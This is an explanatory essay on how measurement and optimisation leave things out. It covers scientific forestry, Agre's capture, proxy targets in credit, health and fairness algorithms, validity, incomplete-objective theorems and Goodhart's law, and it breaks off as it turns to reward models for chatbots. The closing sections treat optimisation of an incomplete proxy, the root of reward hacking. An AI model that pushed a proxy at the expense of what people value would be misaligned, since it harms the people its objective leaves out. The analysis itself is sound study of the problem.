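Software strengthens this tendency when a company sells one program to many customers. Suppose a company spends £10 million on a housing program and recovers the cost by charging 400 councils £25,000 each. One council gives priority to people who look after a relative in the next street, but the program has no field for that. If adding and maintaining the field for a single customer would cost £60,000, the council has to pay more than twice the price of the program or drop its rule. Neil Pollock, Robin Williams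 and Luciana D'Adderio (2007) studied how software suppliers turn the differing requests of many organisations into one product, a process they called "generification". A rule that only one customer wants is an obvious candidate for removal. Categories designed for one group of offices can therefore end up governing people in places the designers have never visited.

### What the German foresters counted

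In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James Scott used the word "legibility" for the way states arrange people and things so that officials can count and manage them. Surnames, land registers and standard weights help officials do this. Scott's opening example is the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century, when wood was scarce and governments wanted to know how much revenue their forests would bring in.

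The foresters counted timber. They left out the leaves that fed animals, the branches that villagers used for fences and kindling, the bark for tanning and the sap for resin. They also left out the grazing, trapping and gathering that went on among the trees. In one early method, assistants walked through a measured plot carrying nails in five colours, one colour for each size of tree, and hammered the right nail into every tree they passed. If they set out with 500 nails of one colour and returned with 380, the plot contained 120 trees of that size. Mathematicians worked out how much usable wood a standard tree of each size would contain. The estimate for the whole forest was then

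timber = (n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … + n₅v₅) × (area of forest / area of plot)

where n is the number of trees of each size and v is the wood in a standard tree of that size.

Real forests did not fit this description well. The foresters then cleared the undergrowth, reduced the number of species, often to one, such as Norway spruce, and planted the trees all at once in straight rows. The new trees did resemble the standard tree, and crews with little training could look after them.

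The first crop grew very well. Problems appeared with the second, and took about a century to become clear because the trees needed some 80 years to mature. The first spruces had grown in soil enriched by the old mixed forest, but clearing away dead wood and undergrowth had interrupted that enrichment. Trees of the same age and species were also more vulnerable to storms and insects. Scott cites an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and brought in ants and spiders to replace some of what they had removed.

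Scott makes the failure sound more complete than it appears from these figures. He links it to the German word *Waldsterben*, "forest death", which became widely known only in the 1980s, in a debate about air pollution. A treasury might even have accepted this trade-off knowingly. At 3 per cent interest, money that arrives 80 years later is worth less than a tenth as much, so losing a quarter of the second crop costs a little over 2 per cent of the value of the first. The villagers had no such compensation. The formula did not count their fodder and firewood, which they lost as soon as the clearing began.

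### Rearranging work so that a computer can record it

Philip Agre, who criticised AI's use of the word "planning", described a similar change in workplaces. People who worry about computers and privacy often picture someone watching them, like the secret police. In *Surveillance and capture* (1994), Agre contrasted this picture with "capture", in which organisations rearrange an activity so that computers can follow it as it happens. Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, divides the process into five stages, with a library as one of the examples:

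1. Analysis: a systems analyst reduces the activity to a list of things and actions. The library has borrowers and books, and people can check a book out, return it or declare it missing.
2. Articulation: the analyst writes a "grammar", a set of rules that generates every permitted sequence of actions.
3. Imposition: the organisation gets people to act in ways that fit the grammar. The library might install a theft detector and put a guard by the door, so that nobody leaves with a book that has not gone through the desk.
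4. Instrumentation: the organisation sets up ways to record each action. Library staff stick bar codes on the books and scan them.
5. Elaboration: as the records build up, people find other uses for them, including advice, quality control, marketing and the surveillance of staff.

Imposition is the point at which people start to change what they do to fit the ontology. Suppose a library borrower finishes a novel and hands it to a friend. This is sensible, but it is not on the analyst's list of actions. The database still shows the book as checked out to the first borrower, so she will be fined if her friend loses it. They can avoid this by returning the book and having the friend check it out. SHRDLU's database stayed correct because the program itself made every change in its world. A library cannot make every change itself, so it has to persuade borrowers to report theirs.

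Agre lists the drawbacks of capture. People have to swipe cards, fill in forms and describe what they do in a fixed vocabulary. They may resent it, do it carelessly, or work less well because of the time it takes. A system that requires more structured information can do more with it, but someone has to supply the structure. His example is software that records the reasons behind an engineering design. Detailed records are useful later, but designers who must split their reasoning into tiny units may lose more time than the records save.

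A designer can also let the computer guess what people's behaviour means. Agre discusses a public display with a camera that treats a glance as a sign of interest in the current topic. A wrong guess does almost no harm in this case, but the display's builders noticed that passers-by wanted clearer signals about how to control it. Once people move their heads to operate a machine, they are following its grammar. Agre expected guessing to fail annoyingly in settings such as business meetings, where a device must tell small talk from the first item on the agenda.

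Language models have made that kind of guess much better than it was in 2001, so organisations may no longer need such rigid forms. The difficulty remains when money or a penalty depends on the answer. If a care company pays its staff for each visit, both sides need a record of when the visit begins and ends, because a guess that is probably right will not settle a dispute.

### The case for leaving things out

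Henry Farrell and his colleagues think that large societies could not coordinate without reductions of this kind. A person can know a few hundred neighbours well, but not millions of strangers. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models to markets, bureaucracies and elections, all of which turn a huge amount of detail into a summary that people can use. The paper calls such summaries lossy, meaning "incomplete, selective, and uninvertible". Uninvertible means that nobody can work back from the summary to the details. "Coarse-graining", a related term from physics, means describing the broad pattern and dropping fine detail. A thermometer reading, for instance, leaves out the position of each molecule.

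In 1945, Hayek used the price of tin as an example of a useful summary. When the price rises, manufacturers use less tin without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. If each of them had to investigate the cause first, they would respond more slowly and probably less well. Leaving out the cause helps here because it lets people concentrate on things they know about.

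Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that such summaries can do harm. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. Prices can also leave out the damage from carbon emissions. A carbon tax adds some of that damage to the price, but a state has to impose it. Farrell and colleagues add that protections such as deposit insurance and election law came from long efforts by people inside and outside these institutions.

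Richard Danzig makes a similar comparison in a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He treats markets, bureaucracies and machines as systems that reduce reality to narrow inputs: prices, entries on forms and bits. At first, people often described each as a reliable and neutral way to make decisions. Failures later exposed the values built into markets and bureaucracies, and attempts to regulate them followed. Danzig thinks the same will probably happen with machine intelligence.

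A summary can also serve one side better than another. William Cronon's history of Chicago, *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), describes how nineteenth-century merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers in distant cities could order it without seeing it. Each grade covered a range of quality, and the owners of the grain elevators could exploit that. They could buy a load that fell just short of a grade at the lower grade's price, mix it with grain well above the line, and sell it all at the higher grade's price. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain what was wrong with a system that looked purely technical. The answer was better rules and inspection, since without grades the farmers would have had a much smaller market.

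### Categories as protection

Some people are safer when an official knows less about them. In 1964 Alabama began refusing welfare to children whose mother "cohabited" with a man, even if he was not their father and gave them nothing. When the case reached the US Supreme Court as *King v. Smith* (1968), officials disagreed about what "cohabited" meant. One thought it required sexual relations at least once a week, another once every three months, and a third once every six months. In two and a half years the number of children receiving this aid in the state fell by about 16,000, or 22 per cent.

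The court ruled that "parent" in the federal law meant somebody with a legal duty to support the child. This definition is a very crude description of family life because it ignores affection, generosity and who lives in the house. It protected the families because it left officials very little to judge and no reason to ask what a mother did at weekends.

Uniform measurement can also find people whom personal judgement overlooks. A large school district in Florida used to rely mainly on teachers and parents to suggest children for its gifted classes. It then began giving every second-grade child a short screening test and sending those who did well for a full IQ test. David Card and Laura Giuliano found that the share of disadvantaged pupils placed in the programme rose by 180 per cent, although the standard for entry had not changed. The rise was 130 per cent among Hispanic pupils and 80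 per cent among Black pupils. Teachers know far more about a child than a short test can measure, but teachers and parents had evidently misjudged some children or not thought to suggest them.

These cases support uniform treatment only where the category suits its purpose. A bad rule harms everybody it covers, not only the people on one prejudiced official's list. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, applied a faulty income calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. A category's purpose can also change. Scott reproduces a map that Amsterdam's statistics office made in May 1941, under German occupation, with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. He points out that the same information could have helped a government to feed these people. The office could make the map because the city already had good records of where everyone lived.

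## How a social question becomes a number to optimise

The points system for housing left open what the points should measure. People settle that through a series of choices, most of them made before anyone writes software. They choose a decision to automate, name the kinds of people and things it concerns, choose what to record about them, pick a quantity to predict (the target), set an objective and its constraints, and decide where the system ends. Each step leaves something out, and different people control different steps.

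Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed these choices at an American business they call CarCorp. One of the two researchers was then working as a data scientist for CarCorp's parent company. CarCorp collected details from people with poor credit who needed a car loan, and sold these details, or "leads", to dealers.

### From a good lead to a credit score

The project began with a manager who wanted better leads so that dealers would keep paying for them. It therefore set out to automate the choice of which people's details to send to which dealer. The manager could have asked which loans the borrowers would manage to repay, or which dealer would charge them least, but those questions were left out from the start because CarCorp's customers were the dealers, not the borrowers.

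The staff then had to define a good lead. Some thought it was a person with a decent salary, others a person who wanted a car that the dealer had in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and narrowed this to somebody the dealer could arrange a loan for. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so a good lead for one could be useless to another.

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied what happens once people start using categories like these. One of their cases is a classification of nursing work from the University of Iowa. Much of what nurses did had left little trace in hospital records, and a standard list of their tasks made the work visible and easier to compare between hospitals. But the list also let managers count and control the work, and nurses could not use it to show work it left out. In *Measurement and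 Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) illustrate Bowker and Star's argument with a website that will not create an account until the user selects "Male" or "Female". The form's designer may regard this as a technical detail, but a user who is neither must enter false information or go without an account.

CarCorp depended largely on outsiders for what it could record. It had processed close to two million leads in 2017, but it knew little about which ones had resulted in loans, because dealers had no strong reason to share their decisions. The law barred it from getting exact credit scores without each person's consent. It had an approximate score range for about 10 per cent of the leads, from either the borrowers or other lending businesses.

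Accurate records can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefit that depends on monthly income. The system added up the wages received within a one-month window, which started when the person applied. If somebody received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both could fall in the same window. The system would then calculate a monthly income of £2,000 and reduce the benefit. It had the right amounts and dates, but not the month each wage was for.

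With so little data on dealers' decisions, the CarCorp team turned to credit scores. Their ranges overlapped, since one supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500. Market research and word of mouth suggested that dealers were much more likely to approve people with scores above 500, so the team simplified the target to two classes, above 500 and below. By this stage they had made a chain of substitutions:

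good lead → person a dealer can finance → dealer's decision → credit score → score above 500

Each substitution was reasonable, but together they changed who might get a loan. With dealers' decisions as the target, CarCorp would have sent people to the dealer most likely to approve them, so most would have had some chance. Under the cut-off, people scoring below 500 might never reach a dealer, even if some dealers had lent to people like them before. The earlier version was not obviously fairer, though, because it would have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions.

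Many leads fell in the range 476–525, which straddles the cut-off, and the best model did only slightly better than a coin toss. The company halted the project. Passi and Barocas report that the staff did not openly debate the ethics of any of this. Business needs, the cost of data and the data the company already had shaped the problem far more than ethics did.

### Setting the objective and its constraints

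The choice of objective can decide who benefits. Passi and Barocas quote a calculation by the journalist Matthew Quirk about American university scholarships. Suppose a university has $20,000 a year to give away, enough for one poor student's full tuition. If its objective is income, it can instead offer $5,000 each to four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. They pay the remaining $15,000 a year themselves, which brings in

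4 students × $15,000 × 4 years = $240,000

With the same data, the university could look for the most diverse group of students that achieves a certain graduation rate, which would probably give the poor student a better chance. The university's managers have to choose between the two objectives, and a more accurate prediction of what each student will pay does not help them choose.

Designers can also set constraints, which rule out some results. To use fairness as a constraint, they have to decide which kind. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because the same share of defendants given it in each group went on to reoffend.

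Both claims can be true. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people reoffend in group A and 20 out of 100 in group B. A program labels 50 people in group A high-risk, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in group B, 16 of them correctly. In each group, the label is right for 80 per cent of the people who receive it, and the program identifies 80 per cent of those who reoffend. But it wrongly labels 10 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend, or 20 per cent, and only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5 per cent. Several researchers have proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program cannot satisfy both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's.

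Jacobs and Wallach argue that this is a disagreement about values. Northpointe's standard lets judges read a score the same way for every defendant, while ProPublica's aims to share the harm from mistakes more equally. If experts argue only in mathematics, defendants are unlikely to have much say.

### Where the system ends

Designers usually draw the boundary of a system around the data, the program and its output, and leave out the people who use the output. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe five mistakes this can cause, which they call traps.

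The framing trap is judging fairness from only part of the system that produces the result. For example, a program might treat two groups equally by recommending pretrial detention for 30 out of every 100 defendants in each. But if the judge releases 12 of those 30 in one group and only 2 in the other, the court still treats the groups unequally, detaining 18 people from the first and 28 from the second.

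The portability trap is moving a design to a new setting without checking whether its assumptions still hold there. Selbst and colleagues give the example of generators and light bulbs from France that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people there paid for electricity.

A designer falls into the formalism trap by treating a formula as the full meaning of a social idea. US regulators have a guideline that the hiring rate for any group should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 25 per cent of the women who apply and 18 per cent of the men, the ratio is 72 per cent. A program that checks this ratio leaves out the legal argument that follows. The employer can try to show that its hiring test was necessary for the job, and the applicants can reply that it refused to use an equally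 effective test that would have excluded fewer men.

The ripple effect trap is to assume that people will behave as they did before the program was introduced. Judges sentence people for several reasons, including deterrence, retribution and rehabilitation. If every file includes a score for the risk of reoffending, judges may give more weight to keeping dangerous people locked up, because that is the aim the score helps them assess.

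Finally, the solutionism trap is overlooking answers that do not need a program. A state that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release anyone facing a non-violent charge by default, so it would not need to score them.

Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers check for solutionism first, asking whether to build something before asking how. They accept that modelling every person and institution around a program would defeat the purpose of a model, and they recommend including at least one social element along with the technical ones. That is sensible, but a designer still has to decide which one. A team that adds the judge to its model, for example, may still leave out what a week in jail does to a defendant's job.

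### Checking what a number measures

Social scientists have long had methods for testing whether a number measures what it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish a construct from its operationalisation. A construct is an idea that nobody can observe directly, such as teaching quality, and its operationalisation is the procedure that turns it into a number. Many American school districts operationalise teaching quality as changes in pupils' test scores.

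Even a simple measurement contains some error:

measurement = true value + error

Averaging many measurements tends to cancel out random errors but not consistent ones. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do it more often and by more, so the average of a million profiles would still exaggerate the height difference between the sexes.

Reliability means that repeated measurements agree as long as the thing itself has not changed. A respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. But a reliable measure can still be a measure of the wrong thing. Whether it captures the construct is a question of validity, which Jacobs and Wallach divide into seven aspects:

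| Aspect | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A jump from 6 to 96 does not |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole idea and nothing else? | Arrests miss undetected crimes and include false arrests |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other trusted measures? | One teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
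| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by mistake? | A measure of social status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that its designers did not build in? | People's heights should help to predict their weights |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already know? | People with lower social status tend to have worse health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers teach to the test |

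They stress that validity is a matter of degree, so a measure does not simply pass or fail.

Computer scientists more often test a program on data that they held back from its training, as in the story of the tank detector. This test cannot reveal a bad target. Suppose that 10 per cent of people in each of two districts commit an offence, and that the police arrest half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates are 5 per cent and 2.5 per cent. A program that predicts arrests perfectly will rate the first district twice as dangerous as the second, and its predictions will match new arrest records. As Passi and Barocas point out, comparing the training data with the test data cannot expose an error that both contain.

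### The patients who cost less

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. Ideally, a health system would know how much each patient stands to gain:

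benefit = health with the programme − health without it

Nobody can observe how the same patient would fare both with and without extra care, so health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Developers then used the cost of care to measure need. One widely used program predicted how much each patient would cost the following year from a year of insurance records, using age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, among other data, but not race.

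For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), published in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues could see the algorithm's inputs, target and scores and link them to patients' medical records, which outside researchers can rarely do. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

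At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Clinic measurements and laboratory tests showed that Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores, so the gap did not depend only on which diagnoses doctors had recorded.

Yet the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The study did not establish why. Everyone in it had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other research on obstacles to care such as transport, work and childcare, and on discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors.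 Whatever the reason, a program that predicts these costs accurately has to give the average Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient.

The researchers then simulated removing this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, one at a time, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. Black patients' share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure is the result of manual swaps, not a prediction of what a program with a better target would do.

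To find that out, the researchers trained three new programs in the same way but with different targets. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients each program scored at or above the 97th percentile. These patients all come from the third of the data that the researchers had kept out of training.

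| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also had about 40 per cent more of the illness the programme was meant to manage. They accounted for about a quarter less of total costs, but almost the same share of avoidable costs. Since these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, even a hospital that cared only about its budget would have had little reason to prefer total costs as the target.

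The doctors' check on the scores corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients at each score level but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They kept the rest of the design, which still did not use race. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

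The manufacturer's choice of cost as the target was usual in the industry, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used programs, including this one, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Such a test cannot show whether cost is a good measure of need. That takes separate evidence about need, which in this case was in the medical records.

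The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses and so look healthier than they are. The new target also keeps the original assumption that the sickest patients are the ones an extra nurse can help most, which may not be true. A hospital could test this assumption by offering places to a random selection of eligible patients and comparing their health with that of the rest.

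### Choosing among reasonable targets

*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) says that the racial disparities from using cost as the target were avoidable, and considers the general case in which several targets seem reasonable. A developer can predict one of them, predict a combination, or combine separate predictions. The resulting models may all be good but select different people.

Suppose three patients are competing for one place, and a hospital scores each from 0 to 10 on predicted cost and on predicted illness. Ann scores 9 and 3, Ben 4 and 8, and Cara 7 and 6. Ann gets the place if only cost counts, and Ben gets it if only illness counts. If the two count equally, Cara gets it with an average of 6.5, while Ann and Ben each average 6. The predictions are the same each time, so who gets help depends only on the choice of target.

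Developers still lack a standard way to choose a target. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) lists protocols for assessing a target's validity as future work. One test it suggests is checking whether the predictions for different possible targets are correlated. That could be useful, but it would not have caught the problem at the hospital, because Obermeyer and colleagues found that their three programs' predictions were highly correlated even though one program selected almost twice as large a share of Black patients as another. Developers would also have to compare who is above the cut-off and how ill those people are.

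Developers of language models face the same question when they use one model to grade another's answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these automated judges. A judge that gives an answer the same mark every time is reliable, but its marks could still reflect length or confidence instead of accuracy. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that evaluators of AI systems still give limited attention to whether their tests measure what they are supposed to.

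## What optimisation does to things the model leaves out

A hospital program that predicts cost instead of illness sends help to the wrong patients, but it does not make anyone ill. A system can do more harm when it controls the thing its model leaves out. For example, warehouse scheduling software can shorten workers' breaks. If an objective ignores something that competes for limited resources, a strong optimiser will give it as little as possible.

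In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to this passage, accepts the claim where a system has to push its variables to unusual values to get the best score, but doubts it where ordinary values can achieve that score.

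### Ten units a day

Suppose a warehouse worker has ten units of energy a day. She spends x of them stacking boxes and has 10 − x left for rest. Each extra unit of output or rest is worth less than the one before, and no amount of one makes up for having none of the other. Logarithms have both properties, so let

true value = ln x + ln(10 − x)

The scheduling software counts only output, so its objective is

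proxy = ln x

| Output, x | Rest, 10 − x | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |

From 2 to 5, the proxy and the true value rise together, because the warehouse was producing little and the worker had plenty of rest to spare. The true value peaks at 5 and by 8 has fallen back to its level at 2, although the proxy has kept rising. Between 9 and 9.9, the proxy gains only 0.10, while the value of the worker's rest falls by 2.30.

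A company that tested the software with x between 2 and 5 would find that every increase in the proxy improved the outcome, even if it surveyed the staff throughout the trial. Early gains therefore do not show that the proxy is safe. Software that is better at raising x also makes the outcome worse. A supervisor working by hand might find a schedule that raises x to 6, where the true value is still 3.18, while a program that checks a million schedules might find one that raises it to 9.9.

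### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that this happens under fairly general conditions. Their model makes these assumptions:

- People care about L attributes of the world, such as output and rest, and more of any attribute is always better.
- Resources limit which states of the world are possible, and raising any attribute uses some of them.
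- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L of them.
- The optimiser goes on improving the proxy as far as resources allow, and nobody changes the proxy in the meantime.

So if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If any rest remained, for example, the optimiser could turn a little of it into output and raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

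A minimum need not be a disaster, and the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. Let U(s) be how good a state s is for people, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that resources allow it. Choose any standard u, however low, and collect all the possible states that meet it:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

The theorem requires this set to be compact for every u. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If this holds and a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy completely leaves people at or below u. This happens whichever attributes the proxy includes and however it is optimised, as long as it still leaves something out.

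The guarantee fails without compactness. Suppose one more unit of output always made up exactly for one less unit of rest, so that the true value was x + (10 − x). The software could reduce rest to zero and the total would still be 10. The theorem applies most naturally to things that people value more as they become scarce, such as sleep.

The harm depends on how far the missing attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Suppose the site starts with 2, 2, 6 and 7, a total of 17, and optimises only revenue and engagement quality. The total can rise to 20 on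 the way, but if no attribute can fall below zero, the site ends with 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1, which is worse than the start but not catastrophic.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also explain why the early gains are real. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the benefit people get from a little more of it, divided by the resources needed to provide it. At x = 2 in the warehouse, the sensitivity of output is 1/2 and that of rest is 1/8, so moving a unit from rest to output helps. At x = 9, the sensitivities are 1/9 and 1, so the same move does harm. They proved that if a proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the start, and the optimiser does not waste resources, small enough gains in the proxy also benefit people. A sensible proxy should therefore work well at first, even if it eventually does great harm.

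This proof relies heavily on the assumption that every attribute uses resources, which makes all the attributes compete with one another. The theorem also describes the end state of unlimited optimisation but does not show how soon a real system would reach it.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists had already found a similar problem in contracts between people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents feared they would neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach the basic skills in the tests. The opponents therefore preferred a fixed salary.

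Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even when the measured task is valuable and easy to measure. One of their examples is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not how much care he takes. Suppose he is willing to put in eight hours a day for a fixed wage, does not mind how he divides them, and produces a result worth

√(hours spent on care × hours spent on speed)

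On a fixed wage, the builder can follow the owner's wishes and spend four hours each on care and speed, which gives a value of √(4 × 4) = 4. If the owner offers a bonus for speed, the builder earns more by putting all his time into speed. Even if the bonus gets him to work ten hours, the value is √(0 × 10) = 0. The best contract in this case has no bonus. The result is this extreme because an hour of care takes the builder exactly as much effort as an hour of speed, and because a job done without care is worthless.

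With less extreme assumptions, some reward may be worthwhile. If tests measured basic skills without error and nothing measured thinking skills, the best rate of reward for test results would be

reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills. C₁₂ measures how much harder one kind of teaching becomes when the teacher does more of the other, and C₂₂ measures how quickly teaching thinking skills becomes harder as she does more of it. Let B₁ and B₂ both be 1. If the two kinds of teaching compete and the ratio in brackets is 0.6, the best reward is 0.4. If they help each other and the ratio is −0.6, the best reward is 1.6. If they compete, with the ratio again at 0.6, but B₂ is 2, the best reward is −0.2, so the school would do better to penalise high test scores.

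Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for the theory in business. Where individual sales were hard to measure, electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent agents on commission. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus tied to sales or profits. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's future value, so she has a reason not to damage it to raise this year's sales. These patterns fit the theory but do not rule out other explanations.

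*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this branch of economics to AI. Contracts are routinely incomplete because nobody can foresee everything and writing it all down would cost too much. The paper argues that designers should expect the objectives they give to machines to be incomplete too. The problem is harder with machines because a teacher on a fixed salary will usually spend some time encouraging curiosity, whether because she enjoys it or thinks she should, while a program won't do anything similar unless its design or training has produced that behaviour.

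### When the omitted thing survives

Some things are safe even when they are left out of the objective. The warehouse's objective doesn't include the colour of the boxes, but repainting them would not help anyone stack more, so optimisation leaves their colour unchanged.

Other omitted things improve along with the proxy. Suppose that tired workers stack so slowly that the number of boxes is x(10 − x). If the software maximises the logarithm of that number, its objective is

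ln[x(10 − x)] = ln x + ln(10 − x)

which is exactly the true value. The software will choose x = 5 even though it has no record of rest. In practice the link may be weaker or take longer to appear. If overwork takes ten years to injure a worker's back, and the company can replace her when it does, this month's boxes will not reveal the problem.

A constraint can also protect what the objective leaves out. If the law requires at least four units of rest, the software will choose x = 6, and the true value will be 3.18, only slightly below the best possible 3.22. But the software will go up to whatever limit is set, so the limit has to be well chosen. A minimum of one unit of rest would produce x = 9 and a true value of 2.20. Holmstrom and Milgrom saw that firms use constraints this way when they cannot measure performance well, for example by forbidding staff to sell a competitor's products.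 But a constraint protects only what somebody thought to include and can check.

Weak optimisation may stop before it does harm, but it is hard to know when to stop because the proxy keeps rising after x = 5. To find that point, the managers would have to measure something else or ask the workers.

### Goodhart's law

People often summarise these problems as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original wording, from 1975, was that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines.

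The mildest is regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the goal plus some noise. A company might hire people by a test whose score is partly ability and partly luck. If both are normally distributed and luck averages zero, then for a person with a given score,

expected ability = average + (score − average) × Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(luck))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If ability and luck vary equally, a candidate who scores 20 points above average will on average have only 10 points more ability than usual. The company will be disappointed, but it still does better to choose the higher score.

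In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. The warehouse example leaves that range at x = 5. *Embedded Agency* describes this problem as harder to anticipate than simple noise, because the change can be sharp and may not appear until a system becomes more powerful.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Healthy workers take fewer sick days, for example, but if a company punishes people for taking them, the main effect will be that ill people come to work. In adversarial Goodhart, people game the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils the answers to a statewide test so that her own performance rating would improve.

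In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguished a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are, which is described by the tail of the gap's distribution.

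A simple example shows why the tail matters. Suppose the true quality of some products is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and one record in 1,000 contains a typing error that adds between 100 and 10,000 points to the product's score. A buyer who picks the top score out of ten products has about a 1 per cent chance of picking an error, and usually gets a product with a quality of about 9. A buyer who picks the top score out of 10,000 will almost certainly pick an error. The list will contain about ten errors, and the product with the largest one will come top almost regardless of its quality, so the buyer gets a quality of about 5 on average, no better than choosing at random. If the errors occur mainly in the records of bad products, the buyer will do worse than choosing at random.

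### Reward models pushed too far

Researchers can measure this effect in language models. To train a chatbot, a company can ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model. The score is a proxy for what people want.

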